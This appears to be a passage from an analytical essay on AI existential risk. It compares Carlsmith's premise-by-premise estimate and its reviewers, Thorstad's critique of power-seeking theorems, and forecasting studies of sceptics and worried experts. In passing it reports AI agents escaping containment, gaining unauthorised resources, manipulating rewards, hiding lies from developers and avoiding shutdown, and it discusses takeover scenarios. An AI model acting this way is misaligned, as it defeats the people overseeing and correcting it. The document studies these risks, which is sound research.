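| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures and conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Their method usefully requires people who expect us to survive to explain how. But it also assumes that we will be destroyed unless something on the list prevents it. If the list leaves out one story with a 50% chance of saving us, the moderate optimist's estimate falls to 3.1%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that there may be other stories, though they doubt that adding them would justify strong optimism.

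They doubt that AI will reach a technical plateau, partly because of recursive self-improvement. They also argue that millions of AI systems at roughly human level could be dangerous, and that scaling makes such AI likely. Because they consider the next few thousand years, it hardly matters to them whether AI takes ten years or two hundred to become powerful.

But the speed of growth could easily affect the other three stories. Suppose the alignment fan learns that there will be no intelligence explosion and raises the chances of a cultural plateau, alignment and oversight by ten percentage points each, because people will have more time to work on them. The estimate falls by about two fifths, to $0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0.5$, or 12.6%. None of the four stories involves an explosion, but the estimate still falls this much because the small benefits of extra time compound across three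 of them.

Their case against oversight also relies heavily on the long period. They argue that safety methods are fallible and that AI will sometimes improve faster than our methods of controlling it. If this leaves a risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. They apply the same reasoning to a world in which hostile AI systems keep one another in check, since that balance would have to last for millennia. When a critic raised the possibility of deterring AI, Cappelen and colleagues replied that humans might be unable to deter AIs vastly more powerful than themselves. That reply assumes superintelligence, or something like it, although their first premise does not require it.

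### What probabilities these arguments support

These estimates are hard to compare with those based on the classic argument because they cover different periods and outcomes. Dung's argument concerns this century, so a reader can't simply apply a figure for several thousand years from *AI Survival Stories* to 2100. Cappelen and colleagues also don't count a world where AI holds political power but leaves people free to run their own lives. If humans could never regain control, that world would be an existential catastrophe on the usual definition, and it is one of the likelier results of gradual disempowerment.

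In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano estimated that our failure to align AI would make the future about 10% worse in expectation, but called this "kind of a random number". The figure is an expected loss of value, not a probability of catastrophe. A 20% chance of losing half the future's value, for example, would give the same figure.

The estimate depends most here on the chance of catastrophe if very capable AI arrives gradually. Ben still put the overall risk at 9% without an intelligence explosion, which required this chance to be 18%. In the survival stories, the nearest equivalent is the chance that alignment and oversight both fail once AI is extremely powerful. It is 25% for the moderate optimist and 30% for the alignment fan, so Ben's figure isn't extreme. But Cappelen and colleagues chose these inputs as illustrations, and extra time to respond would be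 a reason to lower them.

The arguments support more than a nonzero risk. To put the chance of catastrophe from powerful AI at 1%, someone has to be 90% confident that alignment will work and 90% confident that oversight will work if alignment fails, which is a lot of confidence in methods that don't exist yet. But to put it at 95%, as Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty would require, someone has to give alignment and oversight each only about a 2.5% chance of working. Competition and dependence are good reasons to expect people to respond badly to slow-moving danger, but not to expect them to fail almost every time.

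## Carlsmith's premise-by-premise estimate and its reviewers

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated existential risk from AI without assuming an intelligence explosion in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke the argument into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get a risk of about 5% by 2070. Open Philanthropy, where he worked, then asked other people for their own figures. They answered premise by premise, so we can check how much of their disagreement is about fast growth.

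### APS systems and the six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It plans agentically if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if that model can predict fairly accurately the effects of gaining or keeping power, for example by stopping people who want to switch it off. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't planning agentically unless it writes the plan to further its own objectives.

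An APS system may be much worse than people at many things, so the standard is lower than superintelligence and in some ways lower than human-level AI. Carlsmith wanted a condition that a dangerous system has to meet, even if some harmless systems meet it too. He therefore has to explain in the later premises how APS systems become able to overpower us.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
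| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% |
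| 6. This is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the chance that all six are true is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

Carlsmith bases his 65% estimate for the first premise partly on Cotra's biological anchors, which don't include an intelligence explosion. His main doubt about the second premise is that collections of specialised systems might do most of the work without needing strategic awareness.

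For the third premise, Carlsmith asks only whether a system will avoid unintended power-seeking in the situations it actually encounters. He thinks it would be very hard to make a system safe in every possible situation, but developers can also limit its abilities and the situations it encounters. To explain why people might use a risky system anyway, he imagines chimpanzees that scientists have bred to be cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees design vaccines and win elections for anyone who supplies food and entertainment, but would take power if that got them more of both. Many people would understand the danger and still hire them, particularly if their rivals were doing so.

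The trillion dollars in the fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to respond. His examples include AI agents that break out of contained environments, gain unauthorised access to resources and manipulate their own rewards. Something close to this happened in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But he doubts such warnings will be enough. If developers penalise an AI for lying, for instance, it may learn to avoid only those lies the developers can detect.

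Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. Low and high values for the premises gave totals of about 1% and 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In his March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he was more worried about premises two to five and put the total above 10%. He didn't give new figures for each premise, but raising those four to 90%, 50%, 75% and 50% would bring the total above 10%.

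### How much of the estimate depends on fast growth

Carlsmith lists five things people often associate with takeoff: very fast progress, a break with past trends, one group getting far ahead, explosive feedback, and a single system that repeatedly improves itself.

He thinks each of these can matter, but that "serious risks can arise without them", and he writes: "I won't, in what follows, assume any of them."

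Carlsmith does give fast growth some weight, though. He describes very rapid progress as a key way that people's efforts to correct misbehaving AI could fail, for much the same reasons Bostrom gives. In explaining his 40% for disempowerment, he says the outcome is far from certain, "especially in slower take-off scenarios". His 40% must therefore average a higher figure for fast takeoffs and a lower one for slow takeoffs.

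Carlsmith doesn't say what those two figures are, but the average limits what they can be. Let $f$ be the chance of an intelligence explosion if the first four premises are true, $d_1$ the chance of disempowerment with an explosion and $d_0$ the chance without one. Then

$$0.40 = f\,d_1 + (1-f)\,d_0$$

The table shows how far his 5.1% would fall if somebody refuted the singularity hypothesis and he changed only the fifth premise.

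| Chance of an explosion | Disempowerment with one | Disempowerment without one | Overall estimate after a refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 37% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 70% | 30% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 100% | 20% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The estimate depends entirely on an explosion only in the bottom row, where disempowerment is certain with an explosion and impossible without one. Carlsmith clearly doesn't believe that, since he describes at length how people could lose control when progress is gradual. The second row seems closer to his view. In that row, ruling out an explosion would lower his estimate by about a quarter, which is more than Ben's tenth but much less than Ann's three quarters.

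The true loss is probably somewhat larger, because slower growth would also give people more time to prevent the trillion-dollar failures in the fourth premise. If that premise also fell from 65% to 55%, the second row would end at 3.3%, and the loss would be over a third. The charge that Carlsmith reintroduces fast growth without saying so is mostly wrong, because he openly says that it matters, though he never says how much of his 40% comes from it.

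His 2070 deadline brings in another, less obvious assumption about growth. The first premise requires only that APS systems become possible by 2070, while the fifth requires that AI has permanently disempowered humanity by the same date. Steady progress might be enough if the first APS systems arrive in 2040 and have thirty years to become overwhelmingly powerful, but they would have only five years if they arrived in 2065. Carlsmith says that his main arguments don't need a particular date and that a later one would raise his estimate. Someone who expects slow growth could therefore give a much lower figure for 2070 than he does and still agree with him about the eventual danger.

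### Aschenbrenner's objection

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, argues in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) that Carlsmith's general argument works only with a more specific premise, either that AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very suddenly ("foom") or that many AI systems deceive people for years in the same way. Otherwise, he expects people and other AI systems to keep a misaligned one in check. He gives China as an example of a powerful, misaligned agent. In his view, it has bad aims, the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, yet other countries contain it. He adds that AI needs computing power, which governments can cut off by stopping shipments of chips or bombing data centres.

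Carlsmith replies that no single AI has to take over. He worries mainly that misaligned systems in general will become far more capable than people and the tools people can control. He imagines many powerful AIs, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. Even if they held one another in check indefinitely, humans would still have lost control, just as chimpanzees have lost control to humans although no one person rules the world.

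Carlsmith's answer to the example of China is a good one. Other countries can contain China because they are similarly capable, and they also share the Chinese people's need for food, air and a habitable planet. A balance of power among AI systems wouldn't protect people who were too weak to be part of it. But his answer also assumes that AI has become much more capable than humans, which the definition of an APS system doesn't require. For the answer to work, AI must keep improving well beyond the first APS systems, though this could take decades.

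They also disagree about what people could do before then. Aschenbrenner suggests that a frightening failure might lead to a moratorium, during which narrower AI systems help solve alignment. Carlsmith agrees that help from weaker AI is one of the main ways things could go well, but he thinks there may be few systems frightening enough to cause a worldwide moratorium and still too weak to win. His argument is more convincing if AI improves quickly, because if AI takes ten years to pass through that range, there will be many chances for a frightening failure.

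Carlsmith says separately that one group might gain a decisive lead under a range of assumptions about takeoff, because advanced AI could bring rapidly growing advantages in science, strategy and AI research. This concern resembles Bostrom's argument. Aschenbrenner is right that such a lead would be less likely if growth were slow, but Carlsmith has another argument for the same conclusion.

### The reviewers' figures

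Carlsmith published most of the reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) and added others later. The reviewers include Garfinkel, Kokotajlo and Thorstad, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Christian Tarsney, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the AI researcher Neel Nanda. The table shows everyone who gave a figure for all six premises. Reviewers could state an overall probability that differed from the product of their answers, and Kokotajlo's overall probability is much higher than that product.

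| | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. Costly failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
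| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |

Aschenbrenner's total is a tenth of Carlsmith's. His confidence that people can correct misaligned AI accounts for only a factor of two, because he puts the fifth premise at 20% instead of 40%. His doubt that APS systems will be possible by 2070 accounts for a factor of 2.6. His lower estimate for the sixth premise accounts for another factor of 1.9, because he thinks AI that people fail to correct would probably have only subtly wrong values, and perhaps better ones than ours. Even if he gave "foom"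 a 10% chance and considered disempowerment certain if it happened, his estimate of the chance of disempowerment without foom would still be 11%. Ruling out foom would then lower his overall estimate from 0.5% to 0.3%.

The same test can be applied to the whole group. Excluding Thorstad, the highest product in the table is about 108 times the lowest. If everyone gave Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment, the highest would still be 34 times the lowest. Views about takeoff may also affect the fourth premise. The software engineer, for example, expects warnings to prevent costly failures but thinks disempowerment would probably follow if they didn't. If everyone shared Carlsmith's figures for both premises, the highest product would be 19 times the lowest. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when APS systems will arrive, whether anyone will want to build them and how hard they are to align.

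Growth may still matter a good deal to some reviewers. Someone who expects an explosion may also think alignment is harder, since researchers would have less time to learn how to do it. But a reviewer can also be pessimistic about alignment for reasons unrelated to speed, and we can't tell from the figures which reasons they had.

The question matters most for Soares, whose row is incomplete because he combined several premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agrees with Carlsmith's conclusion, but his own estimate is above 77%. He gives 85% for APS systems being possible, 95% for alignment being difficult, and 95% for catastrophe once people are using misaligned systems. In his summary of the reviews, Carlsmith suggests that he and Soares may have background disagreements about how easily AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage and how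 likely a sudden takeoff is.

Suppose these disagreements explain all of Soares's pessimism about what happens after people start using misaligned AI. Carlsmith's last three premises multiply to 25%, and replacing Soares's third figure with that would lower his estimate from 77% to 20%. Fast takeoff could account for most of his estimate, but he would still put the risk at about four times Carlsmith's 5%. His estimate could also stay above 20%, because he also expects people to respond incompetently even to problems that aren't very hard.

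### Why Thorstad's estimate is so low

Thorstad's figures multiply to about one in 4.5 million. He gives APS systems a 75% chance of being possible by 2070, higher than Carlsmith's 65%, so his low total doesn't depend on AI being weak or far away. He differs most from Carlsmith on whether alignment will be much harder than misalignment, which he gives a one in a thousand chance.

| Change to Thorstad's figures | Resulting total |
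|---|---|
| None | 0.00002% |
| Disempowerment at Carlsmith's 40% | 0.0018% |
| Disempowerment certain | 0.0044% |
| Alignment difficulty at Carlsmith's 40% | 0.0088% |
| Both at 40% | 0.7% |

Thorstad's total rises 400-fold if Carlsmith's figure for alignment difficulty replaces his own, and 80-fold if only the figure for disempowerment is replaced. If Thorstad became convinced that a coming intelligence explosion would make disempowerment certain once misaligned AI had caused a trillion dollars of damage, but kept his other answers, his total would still be below one in 20,000. His largest disagreement with Carlsmith is therefore about whether AI would have dangerous goals, even though he is better known for criticizing the singularity hypothesis.

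It is also hard to defend such a low estimate with doubts about growth alone. If an intelligence explosion before 2070 had even a 10% chance of leading to this kind of catastrophe, his total would imply that the chance of such an explosion is at most 1 in 450,000. Showing that the growth assumptions are "undersupported" wouldn't justify a figure that low. His estimate makes more sense if he thinks that even an explosion would be unlikely to produce AI that wants to disempower us. Replacing the two figures he differs on most would raise his estimate to 0.7%, above Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's.

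### From wanting power to taking over

In the review, Thorstad asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops the objection separately from his arguments about growth. He distinguishes three claims:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
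- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Thorstad accepts the first claim, but thinks it doesn't imply the others without further argument. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Pursuing something also doesn't mean pursuing it without limit. Most people want some money, but hardly anyone wants permanent control over humanity.

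The usual reply is that AI might lack the values that restrain people. Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is likely, but says it could be trivial. An AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned but would have no reason to overthrow them. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowering them to get it.

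Thorstad argues that the standard examples of misalignment don't show this. In one, developers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Such examples mostly involve simple systems, and current language models understand human instructions much better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It rejected his suggestion of giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

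The answer is good evidence that such models understand what people want, but much weaker evidence of what they will do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also understood that the attack wasn't part of their tasks. But fooling a scoring program is much less serious than accepting the disempowerment of humanity. We can't infer from either case how a much more capable AI would weigh human control against its own objectives.

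Carlsmith's argument also requires less than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. His fourth premise requires only that *some* of the systems in use seek power in harmful ways, whereas Thorstad's claim is about a wide range of intelligent agents. Carlsmith also says that the power-seeking may scale "in aggregate". In his example of AIs that compete for clicks, each AI could want only a larger share of the world's resources, and humans could end up with none even though no AI was aiming at that. Thorstad could answer that decent AIs would notice where this was leading and stop. Carlsmith therefore still needs an argument about how misaligned the AIs would be, but he doesn't have to show that any single AI would want to rule the world.

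### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have looked for a mathematical proof that AI would seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward $R(s)$ in each state $s$. They define the power of a state as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

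Here $V^*$ is the greatest total reward the agent can collect from that state onwards, and $\gamma$ is how much it values later rewards relative to earlier ones. The average is over the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, a state with more options has more power and keeping options open is the best choice.

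For example, suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states, and it can stay in either of them forever. If the three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, the best state is in the room in four of the six possible orders, so the agent avoids shutdown two thirds of the time. If the room has nine states, the agent avoids shutdown 90% of the time.

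Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. The definition of power is too broad to show that they would, because an agent that wants to save whales seeks power in this sense just by putting itself in a better position to save them. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

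Thorstad objects with an example that replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room has two, the best state is in Dreamland in five sixths of cases. The theorem then implies that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, which would be an easy solution to the problem. If a clever agent would instead see that all these states are much the same, counting states doesn't tell us whether it would avoid shutdown either.

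He also doubts that we can learn what an agent is likely to want by reassigning rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that isn't just luck, because he learned his values. An AI would also learn its values, from training that people had chosen. The number of bad things it could do is therefore weak evidence of how likely it is to want to do them. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* extends this sort of criticism to an earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

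Even if some of these points are wrong, the theorems can't support the argument alone, and Carlsmith doesn't rely on them alone. In his talk he mentions them as one of three reasons to expect power-seeking. The other two are that things like energy and technology are obviously useful, and that people with all sorts of aims want money. Thorstad's criticism doesn't affect those two reasons, which still support Goal Realization, but they don't establish how far an AI would go in seeking power.

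Thorstad's arguments about goals affect estimates of risk independently of his arguments about growth. Even an intelligence explosion might be fairly safe if he is right about goals, and a slow takeoff could still be dangerous if he is wrong. His arguments about goals therefore bear directly on the chance of catastrophe without an explosion, which his arguments about growth left largely open.

### Whether six premises are too many

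Several reviewers worried that multiplying so many probabilities makes the final estimate too low, a problem Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are often reluctant to give any claim a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 80% can't reach a final estimate above about 26% with six premises, or about 11% with ten, however strong the evidence is.

People may also fail to update on the earlier premises when they estimate the later ones. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, premises three, four and five each have a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance on its own, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the chance that all three are true is 36.5%, because if one is true, AI is probably hard to control, which makes the others more likely.

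Carlsmith discusses both problems. He also notes that catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, for instance if someone released a dangerous system by accident, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This check offers only weak reassurance, since he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

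Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objects to Carlsmith's framing of the question. He would ask how we reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how we avoid catastrophe. Soares similarly thinks that survival requires many things to go right. The framing can greatly change the estimate. If survival needs six things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 74%, but if catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 26%.

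The objection is a good reason to distrust a low total that comes only from multiplying many moderate doubts. It doesn't show that the total should be high, because some outcomes do require many things to happen, and an argument with few premises can hide that. It also gives little support to Thorstad's critics, since his total is tiny mainly because two of his answers are extreme.

Carlsmith's caution about the first three premises affects the size of his risk estimate more than the share of it that depends on an intelligence explosion. If that caution makes his total half what it should be, the correct figure is about 10%, before any adjustment for takeoff. Ruling out an explosion would then remove twice as many percentage points, but the same fraction of the estimate.

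## What divides forecasters who give high and low risk

If high estimates of the risk depend on the singularity hypothesis, the people who give them should become much less worried on learning that AI won't improve itself rapidly. Forecasting studies can partly test this. In the most detailed one, worried and unworried people disagreed about how fast AI would change the world, but their estimates of the risk would have stayed far apart even if they had agreed about self-improvement.

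The Forecasting Research Institute first measured the gap in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts and superforecasters (generalists with a talent for forecasting) estimated the risks to humanity this century and spent months trying to persuade one another, but the gap between them hardly changed. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38% (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

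The two groups disagreed much less about nearer events. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, earlier than either group expected. The five-year gap between these forecasts doesn't obviously explain the eightfold difference in the groups' estimates of extinction risk.

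### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find out why forecasters disagree about the risk. In April and May 2023 they brought together eleven sceptics and eleven people who were more concerned. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and similar experts whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. Because the organisers chose the two groups to disagree, the study doesn't show how common either view is.

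The participants read, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of the public and political reaction to GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

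Each side could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The two groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, with a median probability of 1% in the low-risk group and 32% in the high-risk group, so the gap isn't mainly about whether a few people would survive.

The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left people alive and prosperous wouldn't count. The results are therefore little help in judging gradual disempowerment, the kind of risk for which an intelligence explosion matters least.

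### Scoring the sources of disagreement

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 questions whose answers might change somebody's mind, nearly all of which would be resolved by 2030. For the most promising questions, participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer should be expected to change a person's estimate. Write $C$ for the catastrophe and $Q$ for the event in the question. The value of information is

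$$P(Q)\,D\big[P(C \mid Q),\,P(C)\big] + P(\text{not } Q)\,D\big[P(C \mid \text{not } Q),\,P(C)\big]$$

where $D$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far the new probability is from the old one:

$$D[p', p] = p' \log\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\log\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$$

An event scores badly if it almost certainly won't happen, even if it would change a forecast greatly. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20% and gives some event a 35% chance. If the event would raise her estimate to 28%, its absence would lower it to 15.7%. Learning whether the event happens would then remove about 2% of her uncertainty about the catastrophe, which is about as much as the best questions did for the worried group.

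A related score measures how much closer two people should expect their estimates to be once they know the answer to a question. The highest-scoring question was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A sceptic whom the study calls Blake put the risk at 0.2%, and a worried participant called Yael put it at 22.9%. They would end up about 30 percentage points apart if evaluators found these abilities and 19 points apart if they didn't. In expectation, the answer would close about 5% of the gap. Most of that comes from Yael becoming less worried if evaluators don't find the abilities, since Blake's estimate would barely change either way.

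### What agreement about self-improvement would change

Three of the questions are close to the singularity hypothesis. One was whether, by 2030, an AI would, without being asked, write and deploy software that is better than itself at writing AI software. Another was whether, by 2030, the computing power needed for the best performance in some major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Both groups took such a drop as a sign of self-improvement. The third was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070.

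| Group medians | AI writes better AI | Hundredfold efficiency gain | 15% economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worried group** | | | |
| Chance that it happens | 10% | 15% | 43% |
| Risk if it happens | 30% | 32% | 26% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 20.7% | 23.1% | 19.8% |
| **Sceptics** | | | |
| Chance that it happens | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Risk if it happens | 0.21% | 0.30% | 0.50% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

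The worried group was five times as likely as the sceptics to expect AI to write better AI by 2030. This does not explain their different estimates of the risk, because when both groups suppose that it happens, the worried group puts the risk at 30% and the sceptics put it at 0.21%.

We can also estimate how each group's risk estimate would change if it adopted the other's beliefs, though only approximately, because the medians in the table come from different people. If the worried group adopted the sceptics' 2% probability of AI that writes better AI, its estimate of the risk would fall from 21.6% to 20.9%. If the sceptics adopted the worried group's 10%, theirs would rise from 0.10% to 0.11%. Swapping beliefs about economic growth would change the estimates more, but the worried group's would still be about 20% and the sceptics' below 0.3%.

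By contrast, the worried group's median would fall from 25% to 2% if by 2030 there were a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. That comparison somewhat overstates the importance of alignment, because experts chosen by the worried group would decide whether the solution counted. Even so, it fits the pattern among Carlsmith's reviewers, who disagreed widely about matters other than takeoff.

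All eight worried participants who answered, and nine of the ten sceptics, said that AI writing better AI without permission would make them more worried. Participants disagreed more about explosive economic growth. Ten of the 22 thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four saw no connection. One worried participant reasoned that if humanity had lived through a year of such growth, it had probably already survived superintelligence.

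However, these figures are a poor measure of how much risk estimates depend on the singularity hypothesis. A "no" for 2030 falls far short of refuting the hypothesis, because the event could still happen in 2035. An AI that deploys its successor without permission is also alarming for a reason unrelated to growth, which is that its developers have lost some control.

The participants also never estimated the risk if the events *didn't* happen. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that risk from the other answers, using the formula that splits a risk estimate into two parts.

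A worried participant called Pascal, for example, put the overall risk at 9%. He gave a 75% chance that AI will write better AI, and put the risk at 10% if it does. The formula implies a risk of 6% if it doesn't, a third below his overall estimate. The medians therefore don't show that self-improvement matters a good deal to some participants' estimates.

Conditional forecasts like these are also unstable. When participants in the worried group spent about ten minutes estimating the risk if AI caused two increasingly deadly incidents, their median was 37%. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, so the incidents now seemed to lower the risk instead of raising it. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the first two questions in the table.

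### Speed and the very long run

The groups did disagree about speed in a broader sense. Both expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group), but they had very different expectations of what would follow.

| Group medians | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
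| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(Medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole.) The very bad outcomes include extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in human well-being. Over a thousand years, the sceptics are nearly as pessimistic as the worried group. One of them said his view of the risk would differ substantially for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

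The strongest argument that speed matters is that the sceptics expect centuries to pass between AI that can do most cognitive work and AI that runs the world. They think many less common tasks will still need people, robots will lag behind, and many companies won't use powerful AI, either because it costs too much or because society decides against it. If they shared the worried group's date of 2045, they would presumably move some of their later risk into this century.

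An intelligence explosion is only one way to get from powerful AI to AI being in charge within a few decades. Cheap robots and rapid adoption would also lead there. By spreading their 30% over a thousand years, the sceptics accept that AI could do terrible harm even if it arrives slowly, which someone whose fears depended on an explosion would deny.

In the forum debate about takeoff, a sceptic called Kim pointed out that many technologies help to make more of themselves without setting off runaway growth. Trucks carry truck parts, for example, and computers help to design computers. She also doubted that AI companies were short of talent. The world has millions of very clever people, she argued, and a company that wanted a thousand times as many researchers could start hiring them, but companies don't because it would cost too much. An AI researcher that costs as much as a human one would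 therefore change little.

Xander, from the worried group, answered that there is no reserve of excellent people waiting to do AI research, since clever physicists would have to change careers and spend years retraining. He expected AIs that do research to cost a small fraction of what human researchers cost, and to get better. Kim replied that Google had plenty of money and still chose not to hire more people. A third participant, Dean, added that data centres take years to build and that chip makers couldn't quickly produce even five times as many processors.

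Kim's argument works for AI that costs about as much as a person, as she says herself, but it isn't a reason to expect costs to stay at that level. Self-improvement was also only part of the disagreement. A sceptic called Gus thought that even a sentient superintelligence would have only about a 15% chance of wanting to wipe us out, and suspected that some of his fellow sceptics would find this too high. Persuading him that an intelligence explosion was coming wouldn't have made him as pessimistic as the more worried participants. On the other side, a participant called Teshi argued, without reference to speed, that humans would by default lose control to any AI significantly more capable than they are, just as other mammals have lost control of most of the planet to us.

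One worried participant, Stella, did see a strong connection between the singularity hypothesis and existential risk. When asked for the sceptics' best arguments, she gave the familiar one that smooth progress would produce many AI systems of similar ability, which would keep one another in check, so that existential risk "may be avoided by default". Somebody convinced by this argument would think the risk much lower if the singularity hypothesis were refuted.

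### Growth beliefs and general outlook

People who expect fast growth tend to give high estimates of risk, but this correlation doesn't show that the estimates depend on that expectation, because both could come from a general outlook. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group trusted such arguments more, and started from the fate of the large animals that humans drove to extinction. The sceptics' outlook makes both an intelligence explosion and human extinction look unlikely, while the worried group's makes both look more plausible, even if believing in one gives no reason to believe in the other.

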